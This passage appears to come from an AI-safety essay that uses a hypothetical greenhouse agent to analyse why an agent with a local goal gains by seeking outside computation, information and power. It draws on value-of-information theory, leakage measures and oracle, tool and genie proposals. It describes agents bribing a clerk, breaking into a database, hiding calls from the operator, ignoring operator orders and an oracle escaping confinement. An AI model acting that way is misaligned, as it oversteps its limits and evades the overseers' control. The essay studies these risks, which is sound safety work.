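Tarsney adds that one agent's gain in power needn't be another's loss. If friends ordering a pizza would each go along with whatever any of them suggests, they all have complete power over the toppings. Similarly, the greenhouse agent may be able to use idle computing time without depriving anyone, but burning the bits in region $h$ uses them up.

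### Budgets, prices and finished tasks

The greenhouse can do without mains water, but not without the agent's thinking. The operator might instead try to limit how much the agent thinks, penalize it for thinking, or give it a task that needs little thought.

Consider a *fixed computing budget* of nine simulations. If the limit applies only to the computer in the greenhouse, the agent can send its problem to the data centre and get back a finished plan. The path is still there, and the outside computer has become more valuable, because the agent can no longer improve its plan by running its own machine for longer. A limit in hours has another weakness, since a faster machine does more in an hour. And if someone in the operator's office can raise the limit, there is a path

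decision → office → budget → quality of later decisions → tomatoes

A budget removes the path only if it covers all computation whose results could reach the agent and nothing the agent does can change the budget. For example, the agent could run on a single machine that is closed off like the water supply, with no way to add hardware or receive results from elsewhere before day 30.

A *price on computation* works differently. Suppose that each simulation costs the agent the equivalent of $c$ kilograms of tomatoes, so its utility is

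$$100 \times \frac{n}{n+1} - cn.$$

After $n$ simulations, one more raises the expected harvest by

$$\frac{100}{(n+1)(n+2)} \text{ kg},$$

and the agent stops when this is less than $c$. This is a simple case of what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle, under which a rational system moves resources around until an extra unit is worth the same everywhere. At a price of 1 kg, the agent stops after nine simulations, which its own computer can handle. At 0.01 kg, it wants 99, and has to go outside for 90 of them.

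A high enough penalty can make outside computing time not worth using, but the agent may still have a reason to seek it. If the computer in the greenhouse broke down after five simulations, the agent would want to run another four elsewhere, even with a penalty of 1 kg each. If a meter counts only the simulations in the greenhouse, the penalty gives the agent a reason to use the data centre, where simulations carry no penalty. If the penalty also applies to all computing in the data centre, the goal is no longer local, and the agent might try to stop the data centre's other customers from running their programs. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a rare exception to the usual drives, an AI system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, but an operator who wants tomatoes would have to balance that goal against the harvest.

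The remaining option is a *task that more computation can't help with*, so that the condition in Omohundro's claim isn't met. Noughts and crosses is such a task, because a small computer can store a perfect reply to every position. The greenhouse would be another if only nine growing plans were possible and the agent could simulate them all. For such tasks, there is no arrow from the outside computer to the quality of later decisions, so the path is broken.

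Few interesting tasks are like this. Perfect play exists for chess, but no computer comes close to being able to calculate it. A search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no obvious stopping point until it succeeds. Even after finishing a task, an agent that is 99.9 percent sure of its answer can use another computer to check it, much as the agent guarding its button could use another star's energy. Agents also need resources other than computing power. A machine that plays perfect noughts and crosses still needs electricity to finish the game.

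## Why would an agent with a local goal want information about the outside?

No amount of computing would show the greenhouse agent which seed is in its soil. Suppose the seed is type A or type B with equal probability. Type A needs a lot of water and type B needs little, and the plants look the same until it is too late to change the watering. The right watering yields 100 kg and the wrong watering yields 60 kg, so an agent that has to guess can expect

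$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 60 = 80 \text{ kg}.$$

The seed supplier has a record of which type it sent. The record is an effect of the seed type, so altering it would change nothing in the soil. But an agent that reads an accurate entry can always choose the right watering, which raises the expected harvest to 100 kg. If the entry is only 90 percent accurate, the agent can still expect

$$0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 60 = 96 \text{ kg}.$$

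Suppose the operator has closed the greenhouse and the agent does all its thinking on a sealed computer, so nothing outside affects the crop any more. Even the less accurate entry is still worth 16 kg to the agent, more than four times as much as the call to the power company was.

### Value of information

These gains are examples of *value of information*, a concept that Ronald Howard introduced in 1966. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, define it as the difference between two maxima:

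$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\ \text{with } X \to D \;-\; \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\ \text{without } X \to D.$$

The first term is the agent's maximum expected utility if it observes $X$ before making decision $D$, and the second is its maximum if it doesn't. The agent may use a different policy in each case. $X$ can't be a descendant of $D$, because the agent can't observe the result of a decision before making it.

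If the supplier's entry is correct with probability $q$, its value of information is

$$40 \times \left|q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \text{ kg}.$$

This gives 20 kg for a perfect record, 16 kg for one that is 90 percent accurate, and nothing for one that is right half the time. A record that is always wrong is also worth 20 kg if the agent knows this.

Information about something can be valuable to an agent even when control over it is not, and vice versa. In the original greenhouse, control of the weather was worth 5 kg, but a forecast was worth nothing, because the agent would have done the same whatever the forecast. As long as the agent can't read the supplier's record, it would gain nothing by controlling the record, but it would gain up to 20 kg by reading it.

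### Chains, forks and colliders

Influence travels only forward along arrows, but information can also travel backward, as when wet ground is evidence of rain. A graphical test for value of information therefore has to consider paths whose arrows point in different directions. Whether information gets through depends on the arrows around each variable in the middle and on what the agent already observes:

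- In a *chain*, such as seed type → record → photocopy, the photocopy carries information about the seed. If the agent has already seen the record, the photocopy adds nothing.
- In a *fork*, such as record ← seed type → tomatoes, the record carries information about the harvest. If the agent already knows the seed type, the record adds nothing.
- In a *collider*, such as seed type → price ← sale, two arrows meet. Whether the supplier held a sale is no evidence about the seed type, but it can become evidence once the agent knows the price.

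As an example of a collider, suppose that type A seed normally costs £10 and type B £8, with an even chance of a sale that takes £2 off both. A price of £10 then means type A, and a price of £6 means type B. Half the time the price is £8, which could mean type A in a sale or type B at full price. An agent that knows only the price can expect 90 kg, and one that also knows whether there is a sale can expect 100 kg. Knowing about the sale is therefore worth 10 kg, but only to an agent that knows the price, even though the sale has no effect on the seed.

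Observing the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the path. A collider blocks the path unless the agent observes it or one of its descendants. Given what the agent observes, two variables are *d-connected* if at least one path between them is unblocked, and *d-separated* otherwise.

Everitt and colleagues prove that d-connection determines which observations can be useful in a diagram with one decision. The diagram admits value of information for a variable $X$ if and only if, after adding an arrow from $X$ to the decision, $X$ is d-connected to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. The supplier's record passes this test because of the fork through the seed type. Last night's football results fail because no path connects them to the tomatoes.

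As with the path test for control, passing this test shows only that the observation is valuable in some model with this diagram. The weather forecast passed but was worth nothing with the numbers above. Everitt and colleagues therefore couldn't prove the theorem from d-connection alone. They also had to construct a model in which the observation raises the agent's maximum expected utility.

### How an observation reopens a closed domain

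Once the agent can read the record, the diagram contains the path

record → observation → decision → tomatoes

The record is now a causal ancestor of the utility, so the greenhouse is no longer causally closed. A check for causal closure therefore has to include any useful observations available to the agent when it makes decisions, as well as the pipes and cables that reach the plants.

The watering decision can't change an entry that the agent has already read. But suppose the agent can first decide whether to ask the supplier for the record. If we treat the later watering as following a fixed rule, the earlier decision has a path of its own:

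request → entry on the screen → watering → tomatoes

The agent now has an instrumental control incentive on what appears on its screen. If a closed greenhouse had a telephone that only carried messages out, the agent couldn't use it to affect the crop through the outside world, but an ordinary telephone also carries the supplier's answer back in.

The agent has no reason to forge the entry, because a false entry would mislead it. If the record is 90 percent accurate, correcting its errors is worth 4 kg. The agent would also gain by stopping a clerk from deleting the file before the agent could read it. These aims are less alarming than seizing a power station, but the agent's goal places no value on the supplier's privacy or the clerk's welfare. If bribing the clerk or breaking into the database were the surest way to get the entry, the agent would do it.

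Everitt, Fox and colleagues mention that some researchers draw an agent's "cognitive boundary" around the events it cares to measure or influence. By that definition, the greenhouse agent's cognitive boundary includes the supplier's filing cabinet, even though its goal covers only the greenhouse.

### Why an ideal agent accepts free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility. Good's proof is the one usually cited, but *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) discusses a neglected forerunner that Hosiasson published in 1931.

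Let $e$ stand for what the agent might observe and $a$ for an action. Good's result is that

$$\sum_e P(e) \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, e] \;\geq\; \max_a \sum_e P(e)\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, e].$$

On the left, the agent looks first and then picks the best action for what it sees, while on the right it picks a single action without looking. An agent that looks can still take the same action whatever it sees, so it can always do at least as well as one that doesn't look. With an accurate seed record, the left side is 100 kg and the right side is 80 kg.

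The proof holds whatever the utility measures, whether that is the weight of tomatoes in one greenhouse or the state of the whole world. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, adds that looking is strictly better than not looking if the agent thinks it might see something that would make a different choice better than its original one.

The theorem holds on average, so true information can still mislead in a particular case. Suppose the agent would water for type A without a record. Reading the 90 percent accurate entry changes its choice from wrong to right 45 percent of the time and from right to wrong 5 percent of the time. The difference of 40 percentage points, multiplied by the 40 kg at stake, gives the 16 kg.

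The proof needs several conditions:

- Looking costs nothing, including time and missed opportunities.
- Looking doesn't affect anything that the success of the agent's actions depends on.
- The agent maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by *conditionalization*, which means that its new probabilities are its old ones conditional on what it has learned.
- What the agent learns is true, and the things it might learn form a *partition*, so that exactly one of them is true in each possible situation.

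The condition about partitions is easy to overlook. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, describes an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position either side. Before looking, this person can bet on odd or even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1. Since the chances are equal, neither bet is worth buying. But if the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the even bet looks worth buying, but it loses because 53 is odd. The same happens at every position, so anyone who looks before betting is certain to lose 60 cents.

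In this example, the possible pieces of evidence overlap, and the person can't tell which one they received. If they could, they could work out that the hand is at 53, because only that position leaves those three possibilities. Some philosophers doubt that evidence can work this way, and Ahmed and Salow argue only that the matter isn't obvious. The example gives little reason to think that the greenhouse agent would avoid the seed record, because an entry of "A" doesn't overlap with an entry of "B". Evidence can also be useful without being certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's argument to agents that learn from uncertain evidence, such as a label glimpsed in poor light.

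Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that having more information can leave an agent worse off if an adversary knows the agent has it and behaves more cautiously as a result. The agent's decision theory also matters. Pettigrew notes that the theorem fails for evidential decision theory.

### Wanting information and responding to it

An agent has a *response incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, some change to that variable would change the agent's decision. Everitt and colleagues show that a diagram with one decision admits this incentive if and only if a directed path still leads from the variable to the decision after the arrows from useless observations are removed.

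Their example is a university that uses a system to predict applicants' grades. In the invented population, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's later grades. If the system sees the school, its predictions respond to race, because a student of a different race could have attended a different school. But race has no value of information, since knowing the school already gives the system everything relevant. If the university hides the school, the response incentive disappears, but race now has value of information, so the system would use it if it gained access.

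Similarly, if an operator cuts the greenhouse agent off from the supplier's record, the agent can no longer respond to the seed type. But the record is still worth 20 kg to it, so it would use any new way to read the record.

Designers sometimes want a response incentive, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of a shutdown button that a system should obey. The tomato goal provides this incentive only if the operator's orders carry information about tomatoes. The agent has a reason to obey the order "water less" if the operator gives it after seeing that the seed is type B. But if the operator gives the order because the village is short of water, an optimal policy can ignore it, unless disobeying would affect the harvest. Van Merwijk and colleagues analyse a setting where a human suggests actions to an AI system, and find that the suggestions can have value because they carry information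 about the reward.

### Several decisions

The greenhouse agent makes many decisions over thirty days, so the test for a single decision doesn't cover its whole task. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove a version for several decisions. Their procedure removes an arrow into a decision if that arrow fails the d-connection test, then repeats this until every remaining arrow passes. Observing a chance variable has value in some model if and only if its arrow survives.

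The repetition matters because removing one arrow can make another useless. Suppose the agent reads the seed record on day 1 only to write a note for day 10, when it will see the record again. The note adds no information on day 10, so the first round removes the arrow from the note to the day 10 decision. What the agent writes on day 1 then has no effect on the harvest, so the next round removes the arrow from the record to the day 1 decision.

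The theorem requires the diagram to be *soluble*, meaning that one can work backwards and find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules the agent followed earlier. This holds if the agent remembers all its earlier observations and decisions, and can also hold for some agents that forget. The theorem doesn't cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions. An agent that decided in advance to heat the greenhouse to 20 °C doesn't need to look up what it chose. Van Merwijk and colleagues leave similar extensions for control and response incentives to future work.

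### Restricting, supplying and pricing information

An operator could limit what the agent can observe. Without a telephone or a cable, the agent has to guess the seed type, and the expected harvest falls from 100 kg to 80 kg. Blocking the record of the seed type may not be enough, because the agent could infer it from the price and news of the sale. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe understanding such proxies formally as an important open problem. A short list of permitted observations is therefore safer than a list of forbidden ones.

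Fixing which variables the agent observes doesn't determine their values. If the operator permits a daily bulletin from the supplier and the agent can send the supplier messages, it can ask for a more useful bulletin. The agent can't influence bulletins that the supplier wrote before day 1. Some early proposals went further and would have restricted what an AI system may think about.

*Supplying the relevant facts in advance* can remove the incentive. If the operator correctly labels the seed before day 1, the agent knows the seed type, so the supplier's record is worth nothing to it. The agent also keeps the full 100 kg. But the operator has to know which facts matter, and can't supply facts about events that haven't happened yet.

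Partial information can leave the agent wanting more. Suppose several suppliers' clerks kept separate records, each 90 percent accurate and with independent errors. The agent orders a number of entries at once and follows the majority, choosing at random if there is a tie:

| Entries | Expected harvest | Less 1 kg per entry | Less 2 kg per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 kg | 80.0 kg | 80.0 kg |
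| 1 | 96.0 kg | 95.0 kg | 94.0 kg |
| 2 | 96.0 kg | 94.0 kg | 92.0 kg |
| 3 | 98.9 kg | 95.9 kg | 92.9 kg |
| 5 | 99.7 kg | 94.7 kg | 89.7 kg |

A second entry adds nothing, because if it disagrees with the first, the two types are equally likely again. But a second and third entry together add 2.9 kg. An operator who checked the value of one extra entry at a time could wrongly conclude that the agent wanted no more.

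The last two columns show what happens if the operator charges the agent for each query. The agent orders three entries at 1 kg each and one at 2 kg. This fits a more general result by Heesen (2013). *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?* shows that before deciding whether a proposition is true, it is best to collect only a little evidence unless the possible loss is very large compared with what is given up to get it.

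The penalty would have to exceed 16 kg to deter the agent from ordering even one entry. Like the penalty on computation, it would also have to cover every way of getting the information, including a telephone call to the clerk.

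## How weak must the links across the boundary be?

Real boundaries always leak a little. Insulated walls let some heat through, batteries lose charge, and somebody may have to open the door. The path test doesn't distinguish a leak that could ruin the crop from one that could reduce it by a thousandth of a gram. To tell them apart, we need to measure *leakage*, the strength of outside variables' influence on the utility. The agent's *optimization power*, its ability to find and carry out plans that raise its utility, also matters. A strong agent might find it worthwhile to exploit a leak that a weak agent would never find.

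### Leakage in kilograms

One option is to measure leakage in the units of the goal. The *natural indirect effect* of one variable on another is the part of its effect that passes through a third. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates it with a drug that gives people headaches, for which they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To isolate the drug's effect through aspirin, imagine withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken with it. If $X$ changes from $x^*$ to $x$, its indirect effect on $Y$ through $Z$ is

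$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*, Z_x}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}].$$

The first term is a nested response like the one in the definition of an instrumental control incentive. Carey and colleagues note that their control incentive exists exactly when, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision has a nonzero average indirect effect on utility through the variable. We can also ask how large this effect is. For the call to the power company, it is the 3.6 kg gained through the grid, not counting the time lost on the telephone.

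The result can depend on the starting point. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment helps only in combination with aspirin. Giving aspirin to an untreated patient does nothing, so the indirect effect measured from there is zero, but taking aspirin away from a treated patient removes the benefit. Similarly, an operator who measured leakage while the agent was idle could miss an outside route that helps only in combination with something the agent does inside. The incentive definition avoids this mistake by starting from the optimal policy, but the operator may not know that policy.

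### Leakage in bits

In *Quantifying causal influences* (2012), Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues instead measure how much an arrow contributes to the whole pattern of outcomes. They treat the arrow as a wire, cut it, and feed the loose end random values that occur as often as before but no longer depend on what happens at the other end. For an arrow that shows the effect of a vaccine, this means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of who wanted them.

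Let $P$ be the original probability distribution over all the variables and $P_S$ the distribution after cutting a set of arrows $S$. The strength of those arrows is

$$\mathfrak{C}_S = D(P \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{P_S(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the possible combinations of values. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

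When a single arrow joins two variables and nothing else is involved, its strength equals their *mutual information*, which is how much we learn about one by observing the other. If we ignore the weather and the power is steady 90 percent of the time, the arrow from the grid to the harvest has a strength of 0.47 bits. If the agent's call raises that to 99 percent, the strength falls to 0.08 bits.

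The wiring is the same in both cases, and a failure would do as much damage. The link looks weaker only because the agent keeps the grid steady. A low reading may therefore mean that the agent already controls the outside variable, the opposite of what an operator would hope.

An alternative is *channel capacity*, the largest mutual information that any pattern of inputs could produce. The capacity is 1 bit with or without the call. Janzing and colleagues say that mutual information measures factual influence and capacity measures potential influence. They prefer mutual information, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from limited data. For the greenhouse wall, potential influence seems the better guide, since the agent may put the grid into states that rarely or never occurred before.

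Their paper also gives reasons not to rely on averages or to check arrows one at a time:

- *An average can hide an influence.* Suppose warm air from a factory adds 5 kg to the harvest in a cold month and takes off 5 kg in a hot one, and the two are equally likely. The average effect is zero, but an agent that knows the weather could gain by getting the factory to run only in cold months.
- *Arrows can matter together when none matters alone*, much as the agent had an incentive to control the pair of power lines but neither line by itself. If three wires always carry the same signal and the pumps follow the majority, each wire has zero strength, but cutting all three would disrupt the pumps.

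A measure in bits, however, ignores the stakes. If a power failure reduced the harvest by one gram instead of 40 kg, the link's strength would still be 0.47 bits, because one could still tell from the exact harvest whether the power had failed.

### Replacing the outside with a forecast

Another way to judge a leak is by how much the agent would lose if it misjudged the outside. Research on *influence-based abstraction* gives a precise answer. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek and Witwicki, 2019) develops this method for a very general class of decision problems. The method removes outside variables from a problem without making the best achievable result any worse.

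Most of the outside affects the domain only through a few variables, called *influence sources*. *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators* (2022) has a diagram in which any number of other outside variables affect the local region only through these sources. For example, a power station's fuel supply, staff and finances affect the greenhouse only through the power the station delivers. In its model, the agent can therefore replace the whole electricity industry with a forecast of whether the power will be on.

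*Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek, 2020) gives the example of a rover exploring a planet. A satellite sometimes sends the rover a route plan that makes its next step more likely to succeed. Whether the satellite sends a plan may depend on its battery and its duties to other rovers, but the rover only needs to know how likely a plan is to arrive. It can work this out from when earlier plans arrived.

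The local model has to include every variable that directly affects the agent's reward or observations. Outside variables may still affect the reward indirectly, so the setting matches a local goal without causal closure. An exact forecast usually takes too much computation, so Congeduti and colleagues ask how much an approximate one can cost. They prove that

$$\| V^* - V^{\hat\pi^*} \|_\infty \;\leq\; 2h^2\, |R| \max_{t,\, d^t} \left\| I^t(\cdot \mid d^t) - \hat I^t(\cdot \mid d^t) \right\|_1.$$

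The terms are:

- $V^*$, the best total reward the agent can expect with the exact forecast
- $V^{\hat\pi^*}$, the total reward it can really expect if it follows the policy that looks best under the approximate forecast
- $\|\cdot\|_\infty$, the largest such difference over all the local model's states
- $h$, the number of time steps
- $|R|$, the largest reward, positive or negative, possible in one step
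- $d^t$, the part of the local history up to time $t$ that helps to predict the influence sources
- $I^t$ and $\hat I^t$, the exact and approximate probabilities of the sources' values, given that history
- $\|\cdot\|_1$, the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities

The history can include the agent's own actions, so the exact forecast covers any effect the agent has on the outside that later feeds back to it. In one of the paper's tests, cars that leave a crossing may affect other traffic lights and so change how many cars arrive later. The inequality can therefore also bound how much an agent would lose by treating the outside as beyond its influence, as the partial agent did when it ignored the effect of its calls on the grid.

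Suppose the crop can gain up to 4 kg a day, and a call raises the chance of steady power the next day from 98 to 99 percent. An agent that ignores this is wrong by 0.01 about steady power and by 0.01 about a failure, so the distance is 0.02. Over three days, the bound is

$$2 \times 3^2 \times 4 \times 0.02 = 1.44 \text{ kg},$$

out of a possible 12 kg. Over thirty days it is 144 kg, which is more than the 120 kg that the crop could gain at most, so it tells us nothing. If a failure costs only one day's growth, the real loss over thirty days is at most about 1.2 kg. The bound is loose because it assumes the worst forecasting error at every step and grows with the square of the number of steps.

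A second version of the bound replaces the distance with $\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact and approximate forecasts. Because of the square root, reducing the divergence a hundredfold reduces the bound on the loss only tenfold.

Congeduti and colleagues think taking the maximum over all histories may be too cautious, and would like to use an average instead. They trained neural networks to forecast the influence sources in three simulated tasks: the rover, a network of four crossings, and two firefighters protecting three houses. The agents' results improved as the average forecasting error fell, and the rover's results came close to the best possible.

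The maximum may be the safer choice, though, for a boundary that has to hold against a capable agent. The training data came from an agent acting at random, which would rarely produce an unusual sequence of events. An agent that searches hard might find the one sequence of calls that gets a strong response from the power company, even if that sequence hardly affects the average.

### Weak links over time

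The idea that one can sometimes ignore weak links is much older. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Simon and Ando (1961) studied *nearly decomposable* systems, made up of blocks with strong internal links and very weak links between them. They showed that in the short run, each block behaves almost as if it were alone. In the long run, the links between blocks matter, but a single variable can represent each block.

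Suppose the greenhouse shares a wall with a packing shed. Air mixes within each building in an hour or so, while heat passes slowly through the wall. Over one afternoon, we can study the greenhouse by itself. Over a year, we can forget the details of the air currents and follow only the two average temperatures. If the greenhouse loses 1 percent of the temperature difference to the shed each day, and the shed warms by the same amount, the difference shrinks by 2 percent a day:

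| Daily leak | Difference gone after 1 day | After 30 days | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 45 percent | over 99.9 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent | 6 percent | 52 percent |

Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how accurate this kind of approximation is for systems that involve chance. The accuracy depends on the strongest coupling between blocks and on properties of the blocks themselves.

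Weak links protect a domain best when the horizon is short. If a wall insulates ten times better, the same amount of heat still escapes, but it takes about ten times as long. An agent, unlike heat, can look for the wall's weakest point, push there repeatedly, and perhaps widen the opening.

### Weak links and a strong agent

An invented example, which comes from none of these papers, shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the greenhouse agent divides its effort between work inside and work outside. Here effort stands for everything the agent can put into finding and carrying out plans, so the total available is a simple measure of its optimization power. Spending $x$ units inside yields

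$$100\left(1 - e^{-x/10}\right) \text{ kg},$$

and each unit spent outside adds $\varepsilon$ kg, however many the agent has already spent there. The number $\varepsilon$ is the leakage.

The best jobs inside come first, so each further unit adds less. After $x$ units, one more adds about $10e^{-x/10}$ kg. The agent turns outward when this falls below $\varepsilon$, which happens once

$$x > 10 \ln \frac{10}{\varepsilon}.$$

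| Leakage $\varepsilon$ (kg per unit) | Effort inside before the agent turns outward |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 units |
| 0.01 | 69 units |
| 0.001 | 92 units |
| 0.000001 | 161 units |
| 0 | The agent never turns outward |

Cutting leakage tenfold raises the total effort at which the agent starts directing effort outside its domain by only 23 units. If the agent's total effort doubled every year, cutting leakage from 0.1 to 0.01 would delay that point by about seven months.

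A weak link also does little to limit how much the agent does outside after that. With 1,000 units of effort, it spends 954 outside if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and 931 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. At 0.01 the agent gets far fewer tomatoes from this work, but the people outside have to deal with almost as much of it.

The numbers depend on how quickly useful work inside runs out. If the harvest instead followed the formula for simulated growing plans, $100x/(x+1)$, the agent would turn outward after 31 units at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and after 99 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Reducing leakage helps more under this formula, but an agent with enough effort to spend will still turn outward at any leakage above zero. The calculation also holds $\varepsilon$ fixed, but a more capable agent might raise it by finding better uses for its time outside.

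### When the outside has only so much to offer

This example favours turning outward by assuming that outside gains never run out and that the agent loses nothing by crossing the boundary. Suppose instead that the agent must give up 2 kg to start working outside, perhaps because it has to take equipment away from the plants. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it still turns outward, but only when its total effort reaches about 76 units instead of 46.

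Now suppose that all possible work outside could add no more than $B$ kg altogether. If crossing is free, the cap makes no difference to when the agent turns outward, as long as the first units still yield 0.1 kg each. But a cap and a cost together can stop it:

| | Crossing is free | Crossing costs 2 kg |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on outside gains | Turns outward after 46 units | Turns outward after about 76 units |
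| Outside gains limited to 1.5 kg | Turns outward after 46 units | Never turns outward |

In general, an agent that must give up more than $B$ to cross the boundary never directs effort outside it, however much effort it has available. Caring about the outside can create such a loss, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, where the gain elsewhere has to exceed $\Delta u_i$.

The capped case applies when the agent can fully satisfy its goal. Suppose it wants at least 90 kg of tomatoes and gets no extra utility from a heavier crop. Once 90 kg is certain, outside work can't increase its utility, so $B$ is zero and even the smallest cost of acting outside is enough to keep the agent inside its domain. The original calculation applies to a goal such as "as many tomatoes as possible", as long as outside work can still increase the crop.

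But the agent can rarely be certain of 90 kg, so it can usually improve its *probability* of success. Let $p$ be that probability if the agent stays inside. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, outside work can add at most $1 - p$, but the gain never quite reaches zero. If crossing has no drawbacks, any remaining doubt can be a reason to cross, as it was for the agent guarding its button.

The incentive to cross the boundary can disappear if crossing carries its own risk. Suppose that after $x$ units of work inside, the probability of failure is $e^{-x/10}$, and crossing brings a 1 in 1,000 risk that the operator notices and ends the run. After about 69 units, the probability of failure is also 1 in 1,000. From then on, crossing can't help, even if it would remove every other risk. Here, more optimization power makes the agent *less* inclined to cross, because it can make failure so unlikely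 by working inside.

This result can fail when some risks come from outside and work inside cannot remove them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a power failure will keep the harvest below 90 kg, and a call would cut it to 1 percent. Calling lowers the risk by 9 percentage points, so the agent will accept the 1 in 1,000 risk that comes with it. A battery that left only a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the crop to a power failure would make the possible gain smaller than the risk of calling. The operator can therefore remove the incentive to cross the boundary without reducing leakage to zero, as long as the agent would lose more by crossing than it could gain.

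The risk of getting caught may also fall as the agent becomes more capable. If an agent that can hide its calls faced a risk of only 1 in 100,000, the same battery would no longer be enough. The result depends on whether greater ability reduces the agent's doubts about the harvest faster than it reduces the risk of getting caught.

One could also limit optimization power directly, for example with a *quantilizer*, which picks at random among the better plans instead of searching for the best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention Herbert Simon's 1956 suggestion to build agents that *satisfice*, meaning that they carry out any plan that passes a set threshold. If the threshold were a 99 percent chance of 90 kg, the greenhouse agent would have no reason to pursue the last percentage point. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would make an agent safe, because it could reliably pass the threshold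 by building another powerful agent to do the job. The satisficing agent needs no outside help if it has a good enough plan that stays in the greenhouse, but a plan that takes over the power station may pass the threshold just as well.

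## How did early proposals for task-limited AI try to keep the agent inside its task?

Between 2012 and 2022, several researchers proposed ways to build a powerful AI system that would do one job and leave the rest of the world alone. Some proposals restrict the system's goal to something small. Others restrict the optimization by limiting the system's actions, its information or how hard it searches. The difference matters because the greenhouse agent's goal is already small, but it still gains by calling the power company.

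### Oracles and tools

One proposal was to limit an AI system's actions to answering questions. Such a system is called an *oracle*. An oracle for a greenhouse, for example, couldn't control the heaters or valves, so the operator would ask it when to water and then do the watering. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined whether people could use oracles safely and found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

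One reason is that answers have effects. Suppose that the oracle gets a high score for an accurate forecast of the harvest. Even if nothing else can leave its computer, there is a path

forecast → operator → tomatoes → accuracy of the forecast

The weather could make a forecast of a 90 kg harvest wrong. But if the oracle forecasts complete crop failure and the operator stops watering as a result, the forecast comes true. Two later designs, the counterfactual oracle and the boxed agent of Cohen and colleagues, try to block this kind of feedback.

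In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a similar limit on actions. He contrasted an agent, which works out the best plan and carries it out, with a *tool*, which shows the plan to a person instead. Route-planning software is a tool in this sense because it displays the fastest route but doesn't drive the car. A more advanced tool would also describe the likely results of its plan and offer alternatives.

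A greenhouse tool would rank plans by harvest. If a call to the power company adds 2.6 kg, the best plan includes the call, and the path now runs through a person:

plan → operator → power grid → tomatoes

The operator can refuse to make the call, which is a safeguard as long as the operator understands the plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to Karnofsky the following month that a plan for a complicated problem has too many consequences to list, so the tool has to select which ones to report. To select well, it would need information about what people care about, and the hope had been that a tool could work without this information.

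### Domesticity and genies

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides methods of control into those that limit what a system can do and those that shape its goals. One of the latter, *domesticity*, gives a system final goals that limit the scope of its ambitions and activities. Bostrom reasoned that although nobody knows how to specify good behaviour for a superintelligent system in general, it might be feasible to do so on a small scale, in a narrow setting and with only a few kinds of action.

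Domesticity requires more than a local goal. The tomato goal is about a small place, but it doesn't limit how the agent gets the tomatoes. A domestic agent would also aim to use only the heaters and valves, and would give up the 2.6 kg it could gain by using the telephone.

Bostrom also explained why an AI system with a modest goal may not behave modestly. A system whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it always has a reason to build more equipment for checking.

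The book also compares four types of system. Here is how each might work in the greenhouse:

| Type | What it does | How it could still affect the outside |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions about tomatoes | Through people who act on its answers |
| Genie | Carries out one command, such as "grow this crop", then waits for the next | Through anything that helps with the command |
| Sovereign | Runs the tomato business for years without waiting for orders | Through anything at all |
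| Tool | Calculates plans and displays them | Through people who carry out its plans, or through the search for a plan |

Bostrom argued that an oracle could have a reason to escape its confinement, because it could then get more computing power and perhaps control which questions people ask it. He suggested building several slightly different oracles and comparing their answers. He also objected that a tool that searches for solutions in a sophisticated way may plan the search itself, and a good plan for a long search might include getting more computers. The operator reviews the tool's output only after the search has happened.

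### Tasks that end

Yudkowsky developed the idea of a genie on Arbital, an online encyclopedia, in 2015 and 2016. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a generally intelligent system that follows a series of limited-scope orders from people. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a system that can paint all cars pink without turning everything it can ever reach into pink cars.

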